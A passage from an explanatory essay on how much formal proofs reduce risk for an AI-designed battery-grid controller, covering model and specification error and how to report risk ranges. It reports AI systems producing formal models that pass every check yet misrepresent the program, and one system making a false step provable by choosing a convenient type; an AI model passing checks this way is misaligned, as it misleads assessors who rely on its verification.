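The model in these proofs describes a program on a RISC-V processor, a relatively simple design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". They also usually use a different version of the C standard library, the basic code that most programs rely on. The theorem therefore gives no bound for the program on an ordinary x86 server, which is compiled differently. Many of the bug fixes should still help that server's owner because they change source code that both versions share, so the search for a proof lowers h even where the proof doesn't apply.

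Proofs that take less work to produce also make it possible to close such gaps. Leip's project began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had published a machine-checked proof about a complete run of an x86 program with the more common library. This setting is considerably more complex, with one routine for comparing strings taking 316 instructions instead of the 14 it takes in the simpler setting. The new proof still assumes one specific processor, an operating system that provides the memory the program requests, and no outside interference. The theorem also does not rule out a crash before the program's main part starts.

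Because proofs take little effort, the battery developer could prove the bound again for every plausible version of the battery software, and for several competing descriptions of how equipment fails. This would be more useful than tightening q. If it reduced the doubt about the world model from 0.011 to 0.005, d would be 0.014 and R would be about 0.0007, 30% lower than before.

#### Cheap models and specifications

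The danger is that developers will also let AI systems write the model and the specification, with nobody reviewing them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck. They describe a benchmark in which language models wrote formal models of real software. These formal models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code. In one case, Claude had to model a particular program that keeps several servers in agreement, but it essentially reproduced a published description of the general method. Its model passed every check but had little to do with the program.

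AI systems that translate mathematics into formal statements have a similar problem. Tolmach and Klaus report that one agent got 89.5% of its statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so about a third of those that compiled were wrong. Another system was asked to formalise a deliberately false step that began with 3^x = 5. It declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies the equation, the false conclusion became provable.

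Suppose an unreviewed AI-written model of the battery grid had a d of 0.5. With u and h unchanged, the total risk would be 0.03 per year without a proof and 0.025 with one. A controller designed with the careful model and never verified would have a risk of 0.0108, less than half that of the verified controller based on the AI-written model. A developer who can do only one should therefore choose a careful model over a proof. The error rates above come from benchmarks and may improve quickly. With these values of u and h, the proof would become the better choice once the AI-written model's d fell below about 0.22, which is still more than ten times the careful model's d.

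If a computer can run the model, Tolmach and Klaus suggest giving it and the real program the same inputs and comparing the results, which takes little effort. Grid engineers already do something similar with recordings of real disturbances. AI could make these comparisons easier, although it cannot supply recordings of disturbances that have never happened.

A successful proof also used to be indirect evidence that the developer had been careful. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that people trusted famous verified systems partly because verification was so demanding and researchers had put their reputations behind it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software a thousandfold. An assessor in 2026 therefore learns much less about the developer from the existence of a certificate, and has to examine the model and specification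 directly.

### Reporting the result

Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead state which properties of which system have been proved, and what the proof assumes. For the battery controller, the assessor also has to report a risk. In the approval document, the assessor should give R as a range, name the assumption that matters most, and say what evidence would change the figure most.

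Littlewood shows why a claim about failure probability needs a confidence figure. The 4,602 clean tests that give 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.001 also give 90% confidence in one below 0.0005 and 50% confidence in one below 0.00015. A developer who leaves out the confidence figure can therefore report the most favorable of these claims. Similarly, a developer who reports only q is reporting the most favorable number in the total-risk formula.

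The assessor can find the assumption that matters most by changing one number at a time. Here h ranges from 0.005 (for a controller whose hardware limits its power) to 0.2 (for a controller tuned to the model's mistakes).

| Change | Total risk per year (R) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0010 |
| q falls to one in a billion | 0.0010 |
| d ranges from 0.005 to 0.10 | 0.00025 to 0.005 |
| h ranges from 0.005 to 0.2 | 0.0001 to 0.004 |

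The assessor could reasonably report a risk of about one in 1,000 per year, with a range from one in 10,000 to one in 200. This range comes from varying only one number at a time. If d and h were both at their highest values, the risk would be one in 50 per year, and the assessor should report that too.

The result is most sensitive to h, which varies by a factor of 40, compared with 20 for d. The estimate of h is also less reliable, because it comes from 30 near misses that happened while people and older software were running the grid. The most useful new evidence would therefore show how the AI controller behaves when the world model is wrong.

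The engineers could recreate the near misses in a separately built simulator, with the new controller in charge of the batteries. If the controller got through 300 such surprises without a blackout, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 1% on the chance of a blackout per surprise. With one surprise every two years, h would be at most about 0.005 and R about 0.0001, close to the regulator's tolerance. If the controller caused a blackout in 12 of the first 30, h would be about 0.2 and the assessor should refuse approval. The surprises would have to differ, since ten variations on each of the 30 known events would be much weaker evidence than 300 separate events.
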